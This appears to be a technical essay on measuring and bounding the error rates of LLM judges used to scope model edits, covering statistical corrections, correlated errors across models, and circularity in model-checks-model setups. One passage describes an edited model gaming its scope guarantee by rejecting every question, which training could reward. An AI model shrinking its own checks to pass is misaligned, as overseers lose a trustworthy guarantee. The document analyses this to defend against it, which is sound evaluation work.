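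Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows what can happen when q₀ + q₁ − 1 is small and the error rates are not constant. On a set of biology questions, one model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than another. For the judge Mistral Large, q₀ + q₁ − 1 was 0.09 on the better model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. Correcting both scores with the same error rates put the better model 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. The uncorrected scores put it 13 points behind. A developer who uses a judge to compare an edited model with the original should therefore measure the judge's error rates on both models' answers.

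#### Estimating how many queries are in scope

The formula can also estimate P(S) from the share of queries that a scope judge accepts. In the base-rate example, the judge accepts 1.094% of queries, and the formula recovers the true in-scope share of 0.1%. But when in-scope queries are rare, the estimate is very sensitive to errors in the judge's assumed specificity. If the developer thinks the specificity is 99.2% when it is 99.0%, the estimate triples to 0.31%. If they think it is 98.8%, the estimate is negative. Measuring specificity to within 0.2 percentage points would take nearly 10,000 labelled out-of-scope queries.

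*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces such negative estimates with zero. It applies the correction to GPT-5.4's verdicts on whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. The model judged three of 94 dissimilar pairs to be similar, which is compatible with a false-accept rate from under 1% to about 9%. The paper's intervals allow for that uncertainty, but they assume that the error rates are the same across all 65,704 pairs, which the paper lists as a limitation.

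*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a version of its method that allows a judge's accuracy to vary between groups of outputs. For a model edit, the same approach could use a separate miss rate for inputs written in slang, but that rate would still be an average over everyone who writes slang.

The guarantee requires reliable labels. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of 54 code directories, and a model calibrated against their scores labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures mostly measure agreement with that model.

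A correction improves an estimate but doesn't change any verdict, so the developer may know that 9,990 queries get the wrong treatment without having fixed any of them.

### Prediction-powered inference

In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) average the judge's verdicts over a large unlabelled sample, then add the average difference between the human label and the judge's verdict on a small labelled sample. This requires no estimate of the judge's sensitivity or specificity and no assumption about how the judge works, but in the basic version both samples must come independently from the same distribution.

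Suppose a judge passes 90% of 10,000 answers from an edited model. People label another 300 answers and find 282 right. The judge passes 270 of those 300, failing 14 right answers and passing 2 wrong ones. Its pass rate on the labeled answers is therefore too low by 12/300, or 4 points, so the corrected success rate for the edited model is 94%.

The human labels alone also give 94%. Their 95% interval is ±2.7 points, and adding the 10,000 judged answers narrows it only to ±2.6. With a worse judge, the interval would be wider than with the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by choosing how much weight to give the judge. With a weight of about a half, the interval in the example shrinks to ±2.0 points, the same as about 525 human labels would give by themselves. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight,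 even if the judge is biased.

Dorner and colleagues prove that if a judge agrees with the correct grades no more often than the evaluated model answers correctly, no unbiased correction can cut the number of human labels by more than half. In their experiments, the reduction exceeded half only when strong models judged much weaker ones. Judging edits may be easier, because checking whether an answer says "Boris Johnson" is simpler than knowing who the prime minister is. But checking the answer to a question about an edit's consequences may not be simpler than answering it.

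The Rogan–Gladen correction doesn't always reduce the need for human labels either. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' replies, and found that human labels alone gave a less variable estimate than any corrected judge did. Their formula implies that if an edited model is right 95% of the time, a judge needs sensitivity and specificity of about 96% to improve on human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was already accurate enough to help on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

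Lee and colleagues also show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the share of right answers differs between the labelled answers and the rest. A developer who fills the labelled set with difficult cases would introduce this bias. The Rogan–Gladen correction still works when the shares differ, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both groups.

Both methods estimate a mean. Neither supports a statement about every answer or identifies the answers that the judge graded wrongly.

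### Setting the threshold from labelled examples

A developer can also choose a threshold that limits the miss rate, rather than correcting for it afterwards. Conformal methods do this by ranking scores. Suppose people have confirmed that 99 queries are in scope, and the developer sets t to the fifth-lowest of their judge scores. If a new in-scope query comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at most a 5% chance of scoring below t. This holds even if the judge is inaccurate, but a poor judge will require a threshold so low that R contains many false accepts.

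The 5% miss rate is an average over both new queries and the choice of the 99 examples. For about one in twenty sets of 99, the true miss rate will exceed 9%.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) gives a stronger guarantee for judges that compare two answers. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen confidence threshold makes the judge agree with people at least 1 − α of the time when it gives a verdict. The method starts with a very high threshold and computes an exact binomial upper bound on the rate of disagreement above it. It then lowers the threshold step by step and stops before the bound exceeds α.

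This procedure met a target of 85% agreement in 91% of 1,000 random splits of Chatbot Arena comparisons. Treating GPT-4's confidence as accurate and setting the threshold at 0.85 met the target in 0.1% of splits. Choosing the lowest threshold that gave 85% agreement on the labelled examples, without the binomial bound, met it in 54%.

An edit judge needs a slightly different guarantee. If one query in a thousand is in scope, a judge that confidently rejects everything agrees with people 99.9% of the time and would easily pass Jung and colleagues' test. The developer should instead bound two rates separately, the error rate among accepted queries and the miss rate among in-scope queries. For example, if people check 29 accepted queries and find that all are in scope, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that at least 90% of accepted queries are in scope, provided the threshold was fixed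 before the check.

### Deferring doubtful cases

The procedure in *Trust or Escalate* starts with a cheap judge and passes a comparison to a stronger model when the judge isn't confident enough. If the strongest model isn't confident either, the system gives no verdict. In the Chatbot Arena experiment, it gave a verdict on 63% of the comparisons. An edit system could send the cases without a verdict to people.

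With deferral, the miss term in the inequality has two parts: in-scope queries that the judge confidently rejects, and deferred ones that people then reject by mistake. Suppose the judge confidently rejects 2% of the in-scope queries and defers 8%, and people wrongly reject a tenth of the deferred ones. The miss term then falls from 5% to 2.8%. How much people have to read depends on how many out-of-scope queries the judge also defers. If it defers 1% of them, people have to read about 10,000 queries to settle 80 that are in scope.

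People may not reliably settle the comparisons that the system leaves undecided either. Jung and colleagues found that human annotators agreed with the majority 82% of the time on these comparisons, compared with 90% on the others. Deferral also doesn't catch confident mistakes, such as the wrong matches that INLAY's verifier scored above 0.97.

Dorner and colleagues add that abstaining can bias an evaluation if the judge abstains more often on some kinds of answers than on others. Suppose an edited model gets 60 of 1,000 answers wrong, and the judge defers 100 answers, including 30 of the wrong ones. If the developer leaves out the deferred answers, the reported failure rate falls from 6% to 3.3%, although the model's answers are the same.

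## Is it circular to bound one model with another?

Human labels are expensive, so developers often let one model check another. In a guarantee about an edit, a model draws the region, and other models may have written the test questions and graded the answers. A sceptic could object to this in four ways:

- The edited model may judge its own scope, so that the edit changes the region as well as the answers.
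- The judge and the edited model may have learned the same mistakes from the same data.
- Models may have written the paraphrases, chosen the hard out-of-scope questions and labelled the test.
- If a second judge checks the judge, something has to check the second judge too.

### When the edited model judges its own scope

A developer could ask the edited model f′ whether an edit applies to a question. The region then depends on the model that the guarantee is about:

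R(f′) = {x : f′ accepts x as covered by the edit}.

Suppose the developer asks the edited model whether the edit about Boris Johnson applies to "whos running the uk rn", and the model answers "no". The question is then outside the region, so the guarantee doesn't cover the model's answer to it. An editor could satisfy the whole formula by making the model answer "no" for every question, but the proof would be vacuous. This could happen without anyone intending it if training rewards the editor for satisfying the formula, because shrinking the region works as well as correcting the answers.

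The remedy is to choose the judge before the edit and keep it unchanged, for example by using a frozen copy of the original model. R is then the same for every candidate edit. SERAC meets this condition because its scope classifier is a separate network. The lookup baseline that Mitchell and colleagues tested also meets it. That baseline measures distances between the base model's hidden states, but those states don't change because the edits are stored outside the model.

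A frozen copy misses the same connections as the original model. If the original doesn't connect "the head of the British government" with the prime minister, its copy will probably leave such questions out of R. The edited model started from the same parameters, so it will probably answer them as before. The proof doesn't cover these questions, and a developer who tests only inside R won't find these errors. De Cao and colleagues' paraphrase filter had this weakness, because it kept only the rewordings that the unedited model treated consistently.

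### Programs that fail together

A separately trained judge helps most when it fails on different inputs from the model under test. Suppose a self-driving car's network and the stop-sign detector in its specification both miss signs covered in snow. The property "if the detector recognises a stop sign, the car slows down" then holds for snowy signs, because the detector never recognises one. The proof succeeds even though the car doesn't slow down for these signs. If the detector recognised them, the solver could find the fault.

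Software engineers studied the same problem decades ago in N-version programming, where several people write the same program separately and the system uses the majority's output. If each program fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, two given programs fail together on one input in a million.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such failures are independent. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each also had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs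 and compared their outputs with a reference program's.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six of those never failed. Yet on some inputs, eight programs failed at once. A blog post, Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), compares the number of joint failures with the number expected if the programs failed independently. It also gives results from a 2026 replication in which Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had coding agents from five vendors write programs from the same specification.

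| Programs | Inputs on which two or more should fail, if independent | Inputs on which two or more failed |
|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal | 127 | 1,255 |
| Coding agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| Coding agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
| Coding agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

The students' programs failed together about ten times as often as independent programs would, and the agents' programs in Pascal and Rust did so about 70 times as often. The agents' three totals are almost identical, which suggests that a few faults common to all three languages caused most of the joint failures, though the totals alone can't confirm this.

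Supporters of N-version programming criticised the original experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accuse them of describing it inaccurately. The experiment's main result has held up in replications, but researchers still don't know exactly why separately written programs fail together. The shared specification may be partly responsible, although according to Shape of Code, no known published study tests this. Another likely cause is that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts they found hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

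Two edit judges with entirely unrelated training could still make mistakes on the same inputs, because they may work from the same written definition of scope and some questions may be difficult for any model.

### Do language models share mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. Among 349 models answering questions that mostly had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

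Choosing models from different companies made only a small difference. In the larger set, sharing a company raised the agreement rate by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by about 8. More accurate models also agreed more often when both were wrong. In the smaller set, two models of average accuracy from different companies agreed on about 60% of the questions both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues' regression predicted about 74% for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate. Models from different companies can also make nearly identical errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two.

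These percentages don't transfer directly to scope judges. A scope judge answers yes or no, so two judges that are wrong about an input always give the same wrong answer. The developer needs to know how often they are wrong about the same inputs. Error consistency, k, comes closer to measuring this. It has the same form as Cohen's kappa, but it counts two models as agreeing when both are right or both are wrong.

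Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extended k to account for different wrong answers and for the models' probabilities. Using the extended measure, they compared each of 130 models with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend, and a preliminary analysis suggested that switching to a different architecture, Mamba, might not be enough to avoid it.

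Goel and colleagues also had nine models grade free-text answers without an answer key. Each judge tended to give higher scores to models that resembled it, with an average correlation of 0.84. After they controlled for the graded models' accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, by 51% to 41%. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't prove that similarity caused the higher scores.

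Kim and colleagues describe one way that bounding one model with another could be circular. A judge without an answer key passes a wrong answer if it would have given the same answer itself. When an edit has a fixed answer, such as "Boris Johnson", the developer can avoid this by telling the judge to look for that answer, but questions about the edit's consequences often have no answer key.

Errors in answer keys may exaggerate how often models share mistakes, because a wrong key makes several correct models look as if they had made the same error. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), which may include such cases, all 37 models were marked wrong on 160 of more than 12,000 questions, and on some of these they all chose the same option. A faulty key is less likely to explain the joint failures that Knight and Leveson found, because their reference program had already passed several million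 tests.

More recent evidence suggests that voting among judges is not dependable. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Weaker models in the vote may account for part of that gap. At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell from the votes which model was right.

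### What a second judge adds

Suppose two judges each falsely accept 5% of out-of-scope inputs, and the system applies an edit only when both accept. If each judge errs with probability p and their errors have correlation ρ, both err with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p).

If the two judges' errors are independent, both err on 0.05², or 0.25%, of out-of-scope inputs. If their errors have a correlation ρ of 0.5, both err on 0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.0475, or about 2.6%. When two judges have the same error rate, as here, ρ equals k, so a developer can estimate it from labelled out-of-scope inputs. The table shows the results for 1,000 such inputs.

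| Correlation | Both judges wrong | Only one judge wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 95 |
| 0.5 | 26 | 47.5 |
| 1 | 50 | 0 |

The second judge reduces false accepts twentyfold if the two judges' errors are independent, but only by about half if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. The judges also disagree less often as the correlation rises. A developer who took agreement as a sign of quality would therefore prefer a pair with a correlation of 1, in which the second judge removes no false accepts.

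Requiring both judges to accept an input also increases misses. If each judge misses 5% of in-scope inputs, the pair misses 9.75% when their errors are independent and 7.4% when their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Correlation therefore reduces the number of misses a second judge adds, but it also removes most of the benefit of having one.

Disagreements are still a useful warning. Knight and Leveson describe a railway system in the Gothenburg area that ran two programs and turned the signals red whenever their results differed. An edit system could likewise send an input to a person when its judges disagree, but the person would not see the 26 inputs in a thousand on which both judges are wrong.

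A thousand labelled out-of-scope inputs are enough to tell 2.5 joint errors from 26. Much lower joint error rates are impractical to check. If three judges each falsely accept 1% of out-of-scope inputs and their errors are independent, all three do so on one input in a million. To confirm with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, people would have to label about three million inputs and find no joint errors. Butler and Finelli reach the same conclusion about software that must almost never fail in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence at such low failure rates, and that the subjective arguments for it are too weak to make it an axiom.

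The inequality that bounds failures on S doesn't assume independence, because it already counts every miss as a failure. Shared mistakes undermine the result only if a model with the same mistakes supplied the miss rate or graded the answers.

### When models write and label the test

Suppose a second model labels a set of out-of-scope inputs, and the developer uses its labels to measure the judge's false-accept rate. Both models wrongly call 5% of these inputs in scope. When they make the same mistake, the developer counts the judge as correct. If each model has error rate p and their errors have correlation ρ, the measured false-accept rate is p(1 − ρ). If the errors are independent, the measured rate is 5%, which is correct. At a correlation of 0.5, it is 2.5%. If the same model does both jobs and gives the same verdict each time, the measured rate is zero, whatever the true rate is.

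Models helped produce most of SERAC's examples. To find hard out-of-scope questions, Mitchell and colleagues used an embedding model to list the 100 questions closest to each edit. They skipped the closest 50, because some of these might have been paraphrases of the edit, and sampled from the rest. Skipping them reduces wrong labels, but it may also remove the hardest out-of-scope questions, so the test can't measure how the judge handles them.

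For edits such as the one about jazz, Mitchell and colleagues used a BlenderBot model with 3 billion parameters to write positive and negative responses, and RoBERTa to label their sentiment. They then measured success from the probabilities that the edited model, a BlenderBot with 90 million parameters, assigned to those responses. They built the training and test sets in the same way, so if RoBERTa consistently labelled sarcastic praise as positive, the editor would learn this mistake in training and score well for repeating it on the test. SERAC's near-perfect score on this task is therefore evidence that the editor learned the patterns in its training data, but not that people would agree with every label.

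Model-written examples can still be good, and Mitchell and colleagues would have struggled to write as many by hand. A person could check a random sample of the labels to estimate how many are wrong. For SERAC, the sample should also include some of the skipped questions.

### Does the defence hold up?

#### Every proof trusts something

An argument isn't circular just because it relies on an unproved component. Every proof about software relies on some. A proof about a neural network, for example, relies on the solver, the software that runs the network, and someone's statement of what the network should do.

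Knight and Leveson trusted their reference program, which came from an earlier experiment at another institute. They translated it into Pascal and reviewed the translation in detail. They conceded that all 28 programs, including the reference, might share an undetected fault. Such a fault would have strengthened their conclusion, because it would have been one more that the programs had in common.

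If both models make the same mistake and nobody notices, the guarantee for the edit looks better than it is. The need to trust something therefore doesn't justify trusting any particular judge. Trust in a solver is easier to justify, because when it reports a counterexample, the developer can run the networks on it to see whether it is real. The only comparable check on a judge's verdict is the opinion of someone who has read both texts.

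#### Judging may be easier than answering

A model may be able to check a proof that it couldn't find. Goel and colleagues note that AI oversight has shown promise on tasks where checking a solution is easier than producing it, although a model acting as judge might still favour answers in a style like its own.

Judging whether an edit applies to a question may not be easier than answering the question with the edit. On SERAC's hard in-scope questions, the scope classifier made more mistakes than the counterfactual model did once it had the edit. A developer who defends the method on the grounds that judging scope is easier should repeat this comparison with current models.

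#### Different data and a different architecture

Xie and colleagues consider it crucial to train the specification network on a different dataset from the network under test, so as to avoid systematic errors, and preferable to use a different architecture. This is sensible advice, but they don't test whether it works, and they don't describe separate training data for the two networks in their own experiments. In their tests with handwritten digits, the classifier and the detectors both had three hidden layers of ten neurons.

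SERAC follows the advice only partly. On fact-checking, the model being edited was BERT-base, and the standard judge was DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT. They were fine-tuned on different data, BERT-base on claims about a 2017 copy of Wikipedia and DistilBERT on revisions made in 2020. Mitchell and colleagues don't report whether the two models made mistakes on the same inputs.

Kim and colleagues' study suggests that, for language models in general, using models from different companies with different architectures reduces shared mistakes somewhat but leaves most of them. A developer can't assume that a judge from another company makes independent mistakes, but can measure the correlation on labelled inputs.

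#### Testing the judge against people

Testing the judge against human labels is the best way to address worries about shared mistakes, because it measures the judge's error rate without relying on another model. The developer settles on the judge and threshold, then draws a sample of inputs and has people label them without seeing the judge's verdicts. People disagree about some inputs, and they may share misconceptions with models that learned from human writing. But a text's meaning depends on how competent readers understand it, so careful readers are better evidence than another model of whether two texts mean the same thing. When a consequence depends on a fact, such as who the deputy prime minister is, the labellers can look it up.

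Researchers have compared model judges with people on short answers and chatbot responses, but neither Mitchell and colleagues nor Singh had people label whether a stored edit applied to real users' queries.

How often the developer has to repeat the test depends on what the judge evaluates. A judge that grades answers may be more lenient with some models than with others, so Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating it against correct labels for each pair of judge and model. A separate scope judge receives only the edit and the query, so its error rate on a given set of queries doesn't depend on which model the developer edits. The developer can therefore use one test for several models.

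### Where the regress ends

Two of the arrangements described here are logically circular. If the edited model defines its own region, it can satisfy the guarantee by rejecting questions. Freezing the judge before the edit prevents this. If a judge is tested against its own verdicts, it gets a perfect score however often it is wrong, but using labels from another source removes that circularity.

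Shared training data, shared mistakes and model-written test questions don't make the argument circular, because none of them ensures a good result. A judge from the same family as the edited model may be accurate, and a sample of human labels could show whether it is. Until someone collects those labels, the developer lacks independent evidence of the judge's accuracy.

Checking one judge with another only postpones the need for such evidence. Knight and Leveson criticise earlier software experiments for a similar reason. In two of them, the researchers assumed that an output was correct whenever two programs agreed, so they could have overlooked any mistake that both programs made. In a chain of judges, each judge can likewise miss mistakes that it shares with the one it checks. The chain ends when someone compares a judge with human labels, or when a human-readable rule settles the case.

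For example, a developer could write a rule that an edit about a current office-holder doesn't apply to a question that names an earlier year. The rule would reject "Who was the UK PM in 1990?" whatever score the judge gave. It would also wrongly reject "Who has been the UK PM since 2019?", which the edit about Johnson covers. A person can find this mistake by reading the rule and thinking of exceptions, which isn't possible with a network's parameters. But hand-written rules cover only the patterns somebody thought of, so the judge still has to decide most cases.

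A regulator could also supply the judge, as Xie and colleagues suggest. This would stop a developer from choosing a judge that suits the edit, but the regulator would need human labels to show that its judge was accurate. Even if the judge accepted none of 300 inputs that humans had labeled out of scope, this would only support the claim that its false-accept rate is at most about 1%. Adding more judges might lower the true rate, but supporting a lower bound would take more labels.
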